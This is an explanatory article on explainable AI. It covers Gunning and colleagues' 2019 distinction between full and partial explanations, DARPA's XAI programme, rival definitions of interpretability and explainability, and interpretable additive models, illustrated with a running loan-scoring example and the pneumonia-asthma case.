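# Interpretability and Explainability in AI: Full and Partial Explanations and Their Recipients

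## The 2019 paper and the basic terms

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to give people reasons for what an AI system does. When a bank's software turns down a loan or a hospital's software flags a scan, somebody has to act on the result or live with it. How much of the process from input to output the system can show is a separate question from whether the recipient can understand the explanation. The answers often differ because a complete explanation can confuse its recipient, and a single well-chosen fact may be enough.

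In the short article *XAI—Explainable artificial intelligence*, Gunning, Stefik and colleagues (2019) wrote that explanations can be full or partial, and that every explanation depends on the person who uses the system. The article assumes readers know some terms, which a single loan decision is enough to introduce.

### One loan decision

Suppose a bank wants to predict which loan applicants will repay. It has records of many thousands of old loans, each listing some facts about the borrower and whether they repaid. A training program uses these records to adjust the numbers in a formula until the formula's outputs match the known outcomes as closely as possible. The finished formula is a *trained model*. The facts it uses are its *features*, which in this example are yearly income, payments missed in the past twelve months, and years in the current job.

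Suppose also that training produced a very simple scoring rule. Each 10,000 of income adds two points, each year in the job adds one, each missed payment takes away three, and the bank approves anyone with five points or more. An applicant with an income of 30,000, one year in her job and one missed payment scores 6 + 1 − 3 = 4, so the bank refuses her.

The scoring rule and its threshold explain the whole model, since anyone who has them can work out the result for any applicant. Researchers call this a *global explanation*. The sum 6 + 1 − 3 = 4 explains one decision, so it is a *local explanation*. It also shows the applicant that one more year in the job, or no missed payment, would have changed the answer. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), illustrates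 both kinds of explanation with logistic regression, a standard statistical model built on a weighted sum. The weights explain every output, and applying them to one person's figures explains that person's output. A model that people can read this directly is an *interpretable model*.

The bank could instead train a neural network on the same records. A neural network passes the features through successive layers of weighted sums and may contain thousands or millions of weights. If it refuses the same applicant, an employee could print every weight and still not know why. Such a model is a *black box*, meaning that a person can't work out how it gets from input to output by inspecting it. The obstacle here is the model's size and complexity, not secrecy, since the bank owns the file.

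The remaining option is to study the network from outside. A *post hoc explanation* comes from a separate method applied after training. As Phillips and colleagues point out, the method often needs no knowledge of the model's internals, provided it can feed in chosen inputs and record the outputs. Suppose an analyst sets the applicant's missed payments to zero, changes nothing else, and the answer flips to approval. Suppose also that raising her income to 35,000 instead still produces a refusal. The analyst can then tell her that the missed payment weighed more heavily than a modest difference in income would have. This explanation is local. For a global post hoc explanation, the analyst could fit a small decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions, to imitate the network across all applicants. The tree is a second model, and it may disagree with the network in places.

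### The defence programme behind the paper

*Science Robotics* published the article on 18 December 2019. David Gunning, the first author, had managed a research programme on explainable AI at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. He had moved to Facebook's AI laboratory by the time the article appeared. Mark Stefik worked at the Palo Alto Research Center, whose researchers formed one of the programme's teams. The other authors were Jaesik Choi of the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology in South Korea, Timothy Miller of the University of Melbourne, Simone Stumpf of City, University of London, and Guang-Zhong Yang of Imperial College London and Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

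DARPA formulated the programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website for the programme's software toolkit. DARPA's call for research proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), attributes the problem to AI's success. Early AI systems reasoned in logical steps over symbols that people could more or less read, and they could print a trace of those steps, but they were expensive to build and broke down on complex real-world problems. Machine learning worked better because training built the model's internal representations from data, but the resulting systems no longer produced a readable trace.

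The early systems' traces had not satisfied people either. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, an overview from the summer of 2019, Gunning and Aha note that these systems did not give users what they needed to understand them, and that a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation. Developers had something close to a full account decades before neural networks became dominant, and found that it was not enough by itself.

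That history helps to explain why DARPA aimed the programme at the end user, someone who relies on a system's output but did not build it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), presented at a briefing for bidders that August, lists six questions that such a user might ask a machine. "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?" concern a single decision. Three more concern the system's general behaviour, namely when it succeeds, when it fails and when a user can trust it. The sixth is how to correct an error.

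In TechTalks' interview *Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019), Gunning recalled a complaint he had heard from an intelligence analyst. Algorithms recommended items for her to investigate, but her own name went on the recommendation she sent to her superiors, and she would take the blame if it was wrong. He also said that the programme had decided early on to serve "the lay user" and was happy to let others work on debugging tools for developers.

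Eleven teams built systems, and a twelfth team of psychologists, led from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, reviewed the research on how people explain things. Every developer team had to supply an explainable model and an *explanation interface*, the part that turns material from the model into words, pictures or a dialogue for the user. DARPA cited an earlier interface that Stumpf had helped design as an example, but noted that it explained only a very simple text classifier. The test problems came from intelligence analysis and autonomous vehicles, and the agency expected to spend between $800,000 and $2 million a year on each developer team.

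The teams could follow any of three broad strategies. They could alter deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, so that the networks formed features people could recognise. They could train interpretable models and try to make them more accurate, since DARPA assumed a tension between accuracy and explainability that other researchers dispute. Or they could leave a black box unchanged and experiment on it to infer an approximate explanation. DARPA planned to produce a software library that defence and commercial developers could build on, according to its programme page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. The teams tested their explanations on about 12,700 people, according to Turek's 2021 DARPA presentation, *Explainable AI (XAI)*.

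According to Gunning and Aha, DARPA chose the term "explainable" over "interpretable", "comprehensible" and "transparent" for two reasons. The agency wanted to make AI systems easier to understand through effective explanations, and the researchers were interested in the psychology of explanation. Unlike transparency, explanation requires an audience, and DARPA's definition includes one. Under that definition, explainable AI systems can explain their rationale to a human user, characterise their own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future.

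### The passage on full and partial explanations

Gunning and colleagues discuss full and partial explanations in a single paragraph of the 2019 article. They start from the user, writing that every explanation sits in a context that depends on the user's "task, abilities, and expectations". The loan example illustrates all three. The applicant's task is to get a loan next time, so she needs to hear about the missed payment. The loan officer's task may be to decide whether to overrule the model, so it is more helpful to know whether the model often misjudges people with short job histories. The bank's statistician is able to use a table of weights that most customers would not understand. An applicant who expects missed payments to lapse after six months will find the explanation puzzling until someone mentions the twelve-month window.

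The article's examples of users include analysts, judges, operators, developers looking for faults and policy-makers checking for fairness. Gunning and colleagues suggest that each group may prefer a particular type of explanation. This is plausible, but they offer no experiment to support it.

They then infer that nobody can define interpretability or explainability independently of a domain, meaning a field of use such as lending or medicine. This does not seem to follow. The applicant and the loan officer share a domain and still need different explanations, so the domain cannot be all that matters. A standard can also vary between fields while the definition stays the same. "Tall" means the same thing for people and buildings, although a tall person is shorter than almost any building. Similarly, "how far the recipient understands the account" can serve as a definition in every field,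 even though the recipient and how much they have to understand depend on the field. A weaker claim still holds: nobody can judge whether an explanation is good enough without knowing the field and the user.

The article next says, "Explanations can be full or partial." It barely defines "full", adding that fully interpretable models give full and "completely transparent" explanations. As a workable test, an explanation is full if it lets a reader trace every step from input to output, and partial if it reveals only some of the reasoning. The applicant's sum passes this test when it is shown with the threshold of five points. A full explanation can therefore cover only one decision, and a partial one can cover the whole model, as when a bank ranks its features by their average influence over all applicants but doesn't say how they combine.

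Gunning and colleagues also connect interpretable models with "interpretability constraints", which are rules from the domain about how a model should behave. One example they give is monotonicity, which in lending might mean that extra income, with everything else unchanged, never turns an approval into a refusal. Another is that correlated variables should be related in particular ways. Total debt and monthly repayments tend to rise together, for instance, and a bank might insist that the model treat them consistently. Black boxes do not necessarily satisfy such rules. The rules are useful because a loan officer can rely on them without seeing inside the model. They do not make a full explanation possible, however, since a neural network with thousands of weights can satisfy the income rule and still be impossible to follow.

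Partially interpretable models, in the article's words, "reveal important pieces of their reasoning process". The article gives three examples of partial explanations:

- *Variable importance measures* score how much each feature matters to the output. The bank might report that missed payments count for most and years in the job for least.
- *Local models* are simple formulas that approximate a complicated model near one particular case. A weighted sum might match the neural network well for applicants who closely resemble the one the bank refused, and badly for everybody else.
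- *Saliency maps* mark the parts of an input that most affected the output, usually as a heat map over a picture. If the bank's software rejected a photograph of the applicant's passport, a saliency map might light up a glare spot over the date of birth.

These examples do not fully fit the sentence about partially interpretable models, because people can produce all three for a black box using only its inputs and outputs. One of the programme's teams made saliency maps this way, by varying the input picture and recording how the output changed. The article does not say whether such a map makes a black box partially interpretable. It also does not mention that a local model is an approximation and may not reveal any of the original model's reasoning.

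Related work uses "partial" in other senses. Gunning and Aha use "partial explanation" for a condition in the programme's experiments where the system withheld some components of its explanations so that researchers could see which ones helped. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) applies "partially interpretable" to a hybrid model, in which a readable decision tree handles the simple cases and passes the complicated ones to a black box. In a test on bird photographs, the tree settled 57% of the cases without the black box. If a bank used such a hybrid, some applicants would get a full explanation, and the others would learn only why their case went to the black box. Under the 2019 wording, however, the model gives every applicant some of the reasoning.

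### Giving an account and understanding it

In the 2019 article, whether an explanation is "full" or "partial" depends on how interpretable the model is. Gunning and colleagues treat the user as a condition on explanations in general, but they never define interpretability as what a user understands. They also don't keep "interpretability" and "explainability" distinct. They call high-performing models opaque "in terms of explainability", and a page or so later they weigh accuracy against "interpretability".

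A stricter reading gives each word a single meaning. *Explainability* is how far a system, or a method applied to it, can give an account of the system's reasoning. *Interpretability* is how far a given recipient, the person or group the explanation is meant for, can understand that account. Explainability can then be full or partial regardless of the recipient, while interpretability can change when the same account goes to a different reader. This reading goes beyond what the article states, and other writers divide the words differently. The phrase "interpretable model" is an exception because it keeps its technical meaning of a model built for people to follow directly.

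Work outside the article also supports this reading. Phillips and colleagues separate the principle that a system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs from the principle that the intended recipient understands them, so a system can meet the first and fail the second. Neural networks are the extreme case. In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin and colleagues (2018) observe that revealing all of a neural network's mathematical operations and parameters always gives a perfectly complete explanation of it. This counts as a full explanation by the tracing test, but it would be useless to the refused applicant.

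Brevity can also make an explanation more useful. Phillips and colleagues discuss the US National Weather Service alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which gives a reason to act but doesn't explain why forecasters issued the warning. The alert suits its purpose because a wide public can understand it at once and move quickly.

Neither term requires an explanation to be true. A bank could give the applicant a simple but false reason for refusing her, and she might understand every word. The table therefore applies only to explanations that are accurate as far as they go. It also treats understanding as yes-or-no, although in practice people understand by degrees.

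| | The recipient understands it | The recipient does not understand it |
|---|---|---|
| Full explanation | A shop receipt lists every item, price and discount, and the customer can redo the sum. | A tax office sends every step of its calculation, written in statutory codes, to someone who cannot read the codes. |
| Partial explanation | A phone alert gives "tornado warning" as the reason to take shelter. The family goes down to the cellar without knowing how forecasters reached the warning. | A mechanic tells a driver that the car failed its inspection "on lambda" and adds nothing. The driver has never heard of lambda, a measure of the engine's fuel mixture. |

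## How other authors define interpretability and explainability

Writers on AI use "interpretability" and "explainability" in several incompatible ways. Mittelstadt warns in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that the field has no broadly agreed definitions and that his own conventions may contradict those of others. Much of the disagreement is about whether the words describe a model, an explanation of it, or a person's understanding. Authors also disagree about whether an opaque model with an explanation attached counts as interpretable or explainable.

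### One concept, or two kinds of model

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) reviews research from philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to each other. Miller adopts Biran and Cotton's definition of interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, and he uses "explainability" to mean the same thing.

He treats an *explanation* as one way to give the observer that understanding. Another is to design the system to make more understandable decisions. A *justification* gives reasons to think a decision is good, but does not have to describe how the system reached it. If the bank tells the refused applicant that people with recent missed payments default more often, it has justified its decision, but the statement would be just as true if the model had ignored her payments.

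Miller says little about why "interpretability" and "explainability" should be equivalent. The choice suits his subject, since he mostly studies the exchange between the person explaining and the person listening, which "explanation" covers. But it leaves no simple way to describe a system that gives a complete account nobody can follow, because by his definition such a system is low in both interpretability and explainability.

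In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls a model *interpretable* if its form is restricted so that it is useful to someone or respects known structure in the domain. She uses *explainable* machine learning to mean creating a second model to explain a black box that has already been trained. Her black boxes include both functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and simple ones that an owner keeps secret. The bank's points rule would therefore be a black box to applicants if the bank refused to publish it.

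Rudin separates "interpretable" from "explainable" because she wants people to look for an interpretable model before they try to explain a black box, and she thinks the word "explanation" makes explaining a black box sound better than it is. She would rather call most post hoc explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends", because they may not reflect what the black box computes. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, add that most authors assume a black box will be explained and don't ask whether an interpretable model would be just as accurate.

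The 2021 paper also turns the definition into a training problem. The training program looks for the model with the lowest value of

average loss + *C* × interpretability penalty,

and it may have to obey fixed constraints as well. The loss measures the model's errors, the penalty measures whatever makes a model hard to read in that domain, and *C* sets how much accuracy the builder would give up for readability. Suppose the bank trains a decision tree, counts the share of old loans it gets wrong as the loss, and uses the number of *leaves*, the end points where the tree gives its answer, as the penalty. With *C* at 0.001, a tree with 2,000 leaves scores at least 2. A tree with one leaf, which gives every applicant the same answer, scores at most 1.001, so the program would never choose the larger tree.

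The appropriate interpretability penalty depends on the domain. Rudin and colleagues point out that using only a few pixels would not make an image classifier interpretable, and they doubt that interpretability has a single best definition.

This distinction is still in use. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) defines interpretability as how well a human can understand a model's internal mechanics, and explainability as the ability to give a reason after the fact. It classifies the decision tree at the end of its system as interpretable.

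Labelling whole families of models as interpretable is risky. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that no family is intrinsically interpretable, and that a deep decision tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, also found that a tree's path can include redundant checks. Suppose a tree first checks whether an applicant has held her job for two years. Whatever the result, it then checks whether she has missed a payment, and refuses her if she has. The job check is on her path but has no effect on the decision. In one of their examples, a tree for judging tic-tac-toe positions, two of five features were enough to determine the prediction for a particular input. They conclude that people will usually fail to spot such redundancy, so even "interpretable" models need software to compute their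 explanations. This is less of a problem for Rudin's definition, which requires a suitable constraint and doesn't claim that every tree has one.

In *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, Leblanc (2023) keeps Rudin's division but makes interpretability depend on a particular person, whom he calls the judge. A model is interpretable to the degree that the judge can understand its decisions from the model alone. Explainability refers to methods that present information the model itself doesn't show. Leblanc argues that interpretable models need these methods too. He illustrates this with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that yield almost the same straight-line formula although their plots look completely different. Someone who read only the formula couldn't tell which dataset it came from.

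### Passive and active properties, and completeness

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) object to the "interchangeable misuse" of interpretability and explainability. They describe interpretability as a passive characteristic, the level at which a model makes sense to a human observer. Explainability is active and covers anything a model does to clarify its internal functions. On this view, the bank's points rule is interpretable even when it is not in use, whereas a network becomes explainable only when some procedure produces reasons for its outputs.

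Barredo Arrieta and colleagues don't keep to this contrast. Their glossary defines interpretability as the ability to explain or to provide meaning in terms a human can understand, which sounds active. In their main definition, explainability depends on the audience, because the model's details or reasons must make its functioning clear or easy for that audience to understand. A table of coefficients could therefore make the same model explainable to the bank's statistician but not to the applicant. On the stricter reading of the 2019 article, the account is equally available to both, and only its interpretability differs.

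In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin and colleagues judge explanations by their interpretability and completeness. An explanation is interpretable if it describes the system's internals simply enough for a person to understand, using vocabulary meaningful to that person. It is complete if it describes the system's operation accurately, and more complete if it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. Explainability requires both, so interpretability alone does not make a model explainable.

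Gilpin and colleagues added completeness because they worry about persuasion. People tend to prefer simple descriptions, so a developer who optimises for human approval may end up with an explanation that people trust without good reason. They consider it unethical to offer a simplified description to increase trust when users cannot understand its limitations. They recommend judging a method by how it behaves along the whole range from most interpretable to most complete. The most complete explanation can be very complex. ResNet, a widely used image network, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about ten billion operations to classify one picture.

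"Completeness" in this sense combines how much of the system an explanation covers with how true it is. Other authors use "completeness" only for coverage and call truth "faithfulness". The difference matters because how much an explanation covers doesn't determine whether it is true. The combined standard is hard to apply. In the lecture slides *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Gilpin labels visual cues "interpretable, not complete" and accounts of what individual units in a network do "complete, not interpretable". The second label seems generous, since knowing what one unit responds to is rarely enough to predict the whole network's output.

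### Definitions that start from the recipient

In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for NIST, Broniatowski (2021) uses experimental psychology to describe what people do with an explanation. He relies on fuzzy-trace theory, according to which people store information in several forms at once, including a detailed *verbatim* form and a *gist* that keeps the simple meaning. When people make decisions, they prefer the least precise form that still distinguishes between their options.

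Broniatowski bases his two terms on this theory. An *interpretation* is a gist that tells a person what an output means in context, given that person's goals and background knowledge. An *explanation* describes the mechanism that produced the output, regardless of what the output means to anyone. If a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow. The interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

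His medical example shows how much an explanation and an interpretation can differ. A system advises a doctor not to prescribe antibiotics for a throat infection. The explanation lists the symptoms and their weights and shows how multiplying and adding them gives a 5–10% probability that the illness is bacterial. The interpretation, which appears nowhere in that calculation, is that antibiotics almost certainly won't help, may cause unpleasant side effects, and could harm other people by promoting resistance.

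Drawing the gist can take expertise. Broniatowski imagines a table of classifiers that label online accounts as malicious or harmless, when half the accounts are malicious. One classifier is right 52.4% of the time and another 26.7%. A novice would probably pick the first. A computer scientist would see that the first is barely better than tossing a coin, and that reversing the second's answers would make it right 73.3% of the time. Broniatowski concludes that designers must ask for whom a system is explainable or interpretable.

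The distinction is useful, but it is harder to apply than the car example suggests. In another of Broniatowski's examples, an algorithm rejects a rental applicant who has no rental history. He treats the missing history as the interpretation because it gives the applicant something to act on, but calls it a causal explanation when a human landlord gives it as the reason. His usage also departs from the stricter reading of the 2019 article, since the driver who goes to the mechanic has interpreted the light correctly without any account of the system's reasoning.

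Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher begin *What is Interpretability?* (2020) with the philosophy of science, where an explanation has three parts: the thing to explain, the facts that explain it, and a process connecting them. They apply this to a network that classifies breast tissue in mammograms. Somebody could list the values of the image's pixels, every weight in the network, and the rule that the network assigns the image to the most probable class. The classification follows from these by deduction, so the network is explainable. If the network had a million more weights, the deduction would be longer but still valid.

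Erasmus and colleagues disagree with philosophers who would say that an explanation has to suit its audience. They argue that understanding something requires an explanation plus some further condition in the person, such as grasping it. People can therefore have an explanation they don't understand, but they cannot understand something for which they have no explanation. This seems right about how people learn, since students often write down a proof before they follow it. But it makes "explainable" a very weak description. If it applies to every network with known weights, a bank cannot use it to choose between networks.

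Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as something a person does to an explanation to produce another, more understandable one. A *total* interpretation changes the thing to explain, the facts that explain it, and the process that connects them. A *partial* interpretation keeps the thing to explain but uses different facts to explain it, or a simpler process to connect the same facts to it.

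"Total" and "partial" interpretation do not correspond to Gunning's "full" and "partial" explanation, which describe how much of the reasoning an explanation reveals. Suppose the bank first explains the refusal as "0.0002*a* + *b* − 3*c* = 4, which is below 5, so class 0". If a clerk replaces *a*, *b* and *c* with income, years in the job and missed payments, and "class 0" with "refused", every part has changed, so this is a total interpretation. If the clerk then finds a shorter way to do the same sum, that is a partial interpretation, but the explanation remains full in Gunning's sense because the applicant can still trace every step.

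In *GFGE*, a conceptual paper proposing a General Framework for Generating Explanations, Zhong (2026) distinguishes *sense-giving*, which is conveying meaning to someone else, from *sense-reading*, which is making sense of what one receives. Both terms come from research on knowledge management. Zhong defines explainability as the capacity to construct and communicate an account intended to make something understandable, and interpretability as how well an observer can make sense of an event, a model or an account. Sense-giving can succeed as communication even when the sense-reading fails.

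This comes closest to the stricter reading of the 2019 article, but Zhong has two readers in mind. An analyst reads the data, the model and its outputs, then passes selected findings on to a recipient. "Interpretability of a model" is therefore about how well an observer such as the analyst understands the mechanism, and "interpretability of an explanation" is about how well the recipient understands the explanation. A model can be easy to interpret even when its explanation is not, if the analyst explains it poorly.

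The framework also requires a record of where each claim in an explanation came from. The rule "refuse if a payment is missing" might be the rule that made the decision, or it might come from a second tree that imitates a network. The applicant sees the same rule in both cases, but an analyst can read the first directly from the model and needs post hoc analysis to obtain the second. Similarly, a language model's rationale can be readable without showing how the model reached its decision. Zhong tested the framework by coding three published methods without a second coder or a user study, so we don't yet know whether other people would apply the categories in the same way.

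### Two cases

Suppose the bank considers two replacements for its points rule. One is a decision tree with 2,000 leaves. The other is a neural network with a separate program that approximates the network near each applicant's case and writes one sentence, such as "Refused because of a missed payment in the past year." Nobody has checked how well the sentences match the network.

| Definition | Tree with 2,000 leaves | Network with a one-sentence reason |
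|---|---|---|
| Rudin | Not fully interpretable, because nobody can take in the whole tree. | A black box with a post hoc summary of its predictions. |
| Gilpin and colleagues | The printed tree is complete but not interpretable, so it falls short of explainable. | The sentence is interpretable but not complete, so it also falls short. |
| Broniatowski | Explainable, since the tree shows the mechanism. Most applicants would struggle to interpret it. | Interpretable, since the applicant learns what to change. The sentence does not explain the mechanism. |
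| Erasmus and colleagues | Explainable. Interpretable if someone can derive a more understandable explanation from it. | Explainable through its weights. The sentence counts as an interpretation only if someone can show how it relates to them. |

The definitions differ most on the network. Gilpin and colleagues would call it interpretable because of the attached sentence, and so would Broniatowski. The sentence cannot change Rudin's verdict because she applies the word to the model. Erasmus and colleagues fall in between, since they would first want to see how the sentence is connected to the network. If the sentence were false, Gilpin and colleagues would rate it lower on completeness. Broniatowski's definition of interpretation includes no explicit test for that, which is a weakness when the applicant will act on what she reads.

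Whether the tree counts as interpretable under these definitions depends heavily on how much of it the bank has to explain. The whole tree contains 1,999 questions, but if it is well balanced, any one applicant meets only about eleven of them. Lipton makes a similar distinction between the size of a model and the work needed to follow one prediction through it. Gilpin and colleagues could call a single path interpretable, though less complete than the whole tree. Rudin cites a rule of thumb that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two, so eleven questions is still slightly too many. The path might fit within that limit if software removed the redundant questions.

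On the stricter reading of the 2019 article, the printed tree is a full explanation of the model and the path is a full explanation of one decision. The sentence about the network is a partial explanation at best, though the applicant may understand it more easily than the tree or the path.

### Whether the words need fixed meanings

*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 people from industry and academia about software that explains how it processes language. Seven agreed that "interpretability" and "explainability" were interchangeable, and ten took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, including its inner workings. At least two people must therefore have held both views, which suggests that some practitioners know a technical meaning of interpretability but don't insist on it. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how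 common this is.

Broniatowski makes the strongest practical case for giving the two terms fixed meanings. If explainability concerns a model's mechanism and interpretability concerns its meaning for a user, regulators can write a standard for each and developers can test them separately. Erasmus and colleagues similarly argue that many demands for "explainable" medical AI are demands for explanations that doctors and patients can understand, which a hospital does not meet by publishing every weight in its model.

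Researchers seem unlikely to agree on what the two terms mean. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev doubt that researchers will ever accept one rigorous definition of an interpretable model, because the idea is so subjective. Even within one standards agency, NIST, it has been hard to be consistent. Its draft taxonomy of AI risk (October 2021) followed Broniatowski's division fairly closely, linking explainability to a model's operations and interpretability to whether its output supports a meaningful decision. But NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists "explainable and interpretable" as a single characteristic of trustworthy systems.

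Treating the words as interchangeable does little harm in conversation, where people can ask what the speaker meant, but it is riskier in a contract. A bank that orders an "explainable" loan model could receive the 2,000-leaf tree from a supplier who follows Broniatowski, or the network and its sentence from one who follows Rudin's usage. The bank would do better to specify in the contract who has to understand the explanation, which decisions it must cover and how closely it must match the model, and could then use either word.

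## Models that can be explained in full

A supplier who has to explain every loan decision in full needs to plan for this before training. Training searches a set of possible formulas for the one that best fits the old loans, and the supplier can limit that set to formulas people can read. Gunning and colleagues call these limits "interpretability constraints". Rudin lists several kinds, including monotonicity, additivity, *sparsity* (using few features or rules) and consistency with physical laws. Some only rule out unreasonable behaviour, while others make the whole model short enough to write on one page.

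### Constraints and a worked loan score

Monotonicity is a light constraint. Let *f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₚ) be the score that a model gives an applicant with *p* features. The model is monotonic in feature *j* if

*f*(*x*₁, …, *a*, …, *x*ₚ) ≤ *f*(*x*₁, …, *b*, …, *x*ₚ) whenever *a* ≤ *b*,

where *a* and *b* are two values of feature *j* and every other feature stays the same. In other words, raising the feature never lowers the output. The bank might require this for income, and the reverse for missed payments, but a loan officer would still not know how much a pay rise helps.

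Additivity does more. An *additive model* has the form

*f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₚ) = *β*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₚ(*x*ₚ),

where *β*₀ is a fixed starting value and each function converts one feature into a number of points. If every function is a straight line, this is an ordinary weighted sum, like the bank's original points rule. In general the functions can bend, level off or jump. Since none of them depends on any other feature, a reader can look at each one separately, and together they are the whole model. Monotonicity is also easy to check, because an additive model is monotonic in a feature exactly when that feature's function never falls.

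Suppose the bank trains an additive model on its three features and gets the table below. The starting value is zero, and the bank approves anyone who scores five or more.

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Yearly income | Under 20,000: 0. From 20,000 to 39,999: 3. From 40,000: 5. |
| Years in current job | Under one: 0. One to four: 2. Five or more: 3. |
| Payments missed in the past twelve months | None: 0. One: −1. Two or more: −6. |

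The applicant with an income of 30,000, one year in her job and one missed payment gets 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 points, so the bank refuses her again. She would have scored 5 with either no missed payment or five years in the job, and 6 with an income of 40,000. A pay rise of 5,000 would not have changed her score.

A reader can also use the table to predict decisions about people who have not applied yet. Someone with two missed payments can score at most 5 + 3 − 6 = 2, so the bank refuses all such applicants, however much they earn. A manager can see this in a few seconds and decide whether the bank wants that policy. The original points rule could not have treated missed payments this way, because with a single weight the second missed payment lowers the score by exactly as much as the first.

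The effect of one feature sometimes depends on another. A missed payment might matter less for someone with a high income. The supplier can add a term for that pair of features, and a reader can view the term as a grid of points instead of a single column.

Many additive models produce a probability instead of a yes or no. A common method converts the total score *s* into 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), so that a score of zero means 50% and each additional point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Rudin gives a small example of a model that predicts whether someone leaving prison will be arrested again within three years. It has five items about age and earlier arrests, each worth one point or minus one. The total starts at −1, so one point from the items gives 50% and two points give 73.1%. Doctors have used hundreds of similar scores made by hand, but a training program chose the items and points in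 Rudin's example.

Finding a short model that is also accurate can be much harder than training a black box. Older tree-building programs add conditions one at a time, choosing whichever looks best at that moment. According to Rudin, they might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. Checking every possible short model would take far too long, so Rudin and her collaborators developed CORELS, a program that uses mathematical results to discard most candidates without testing them. On criminal records from Broward County, Florida, it found the best short list of rules in under a minute. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those explicitly designed to produce sparse models took significantly longer to train.

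### When a full explanation is too long to use

Anyone can check the three-feature score by hand. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton's test for *simulatability* is whether a person who has the input and the model's parameters can work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. He accepts that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks human limits are tight enough that the ambiguity covers only several orders of magnitude. That still leaves room for disagreement, since three orders of magnitude separate one minute from nearly 17 hours.

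A small decision tree can pass this test but fail it after growing a few more levels. If every path has three questions, the tree has seven questions and eight leaves, and a loan officer could memorise it. Each additional level doubles the number of leaves, so eight more levels produce about 2,000, as in the tree the bank considered earlier. The officer could still trace a single decision, but could not read the whole tree and then describe which applicants the bank refuses.

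A points score fails differently, because every feature contributes to every decision. A score with 300 features takes 300 look-ups and a sum for each applicant, so even the explanation of one decision is too long for most people. Scoring pairs of features as well can make it much longer, because the number of pairs grows from 3 with three features to 1,035 with 46.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained an additive model with some paired terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. The model used 3,956 features and had 4,456 terms. For each of three patients, the paper shows the six terms that added most to the patient's risk, rather than the whole model. One patient had a 93% predicted chance of returning, and the four largest contributions came from counts of earlier hospital stays, including 19 in the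 past year.

This model gives a full explanation by the tracing test, since someone with enough patience could add up all 4,456 terms. A doctor would read only six of them, which is a partial explanation. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that six terms are not the whole explanation, although they also describe the model's predictions as fully understandable. The six terms are still better than a list of important features that a separate method has estimated for a black box, because they are exact parts of the model's own sum and a doctor who doubts them can look at more terms.

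Short models can also confuse people. Lipton points out that the weight on a feature may depend on which other features the model includes. Vaccination might appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model includes features for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Someone who follows every step of the arithmetic could still draw the wrong conclusion about vaccines.

### What a readable model revealed about pneumonia patients

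The best-known example of this problem comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients at home. Researchers compared several kinds of model, and neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, the network had an *AUC* of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

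The researchers decided not to use the network on patients. Another of their systems, which learned readable rules, had found in the records that people with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. In lecture slides, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. If a hospital had used the prediction to send these patients home, it would have taken away the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

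The researchers assumed that the network had learned the same pattern, and they knew ways to correct it, such as removing the asthma feature or retraining the network without the asthma patients. But according to Caruana and colleagues, they worried that the network might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. For example, pregnant women might also have received unusually intensive care, and the network could then have recommended sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowered risk but let them change the weight by hand.

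Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with 46 features and ten paired terms on records of 14,199 patients from the same project. The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk, and an expert could correct the model by deleting the term or redrawing the graph. The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, says that the 1990s network had probably learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease as well. Nobody realised at the time because the rule-based system had no rules about them.

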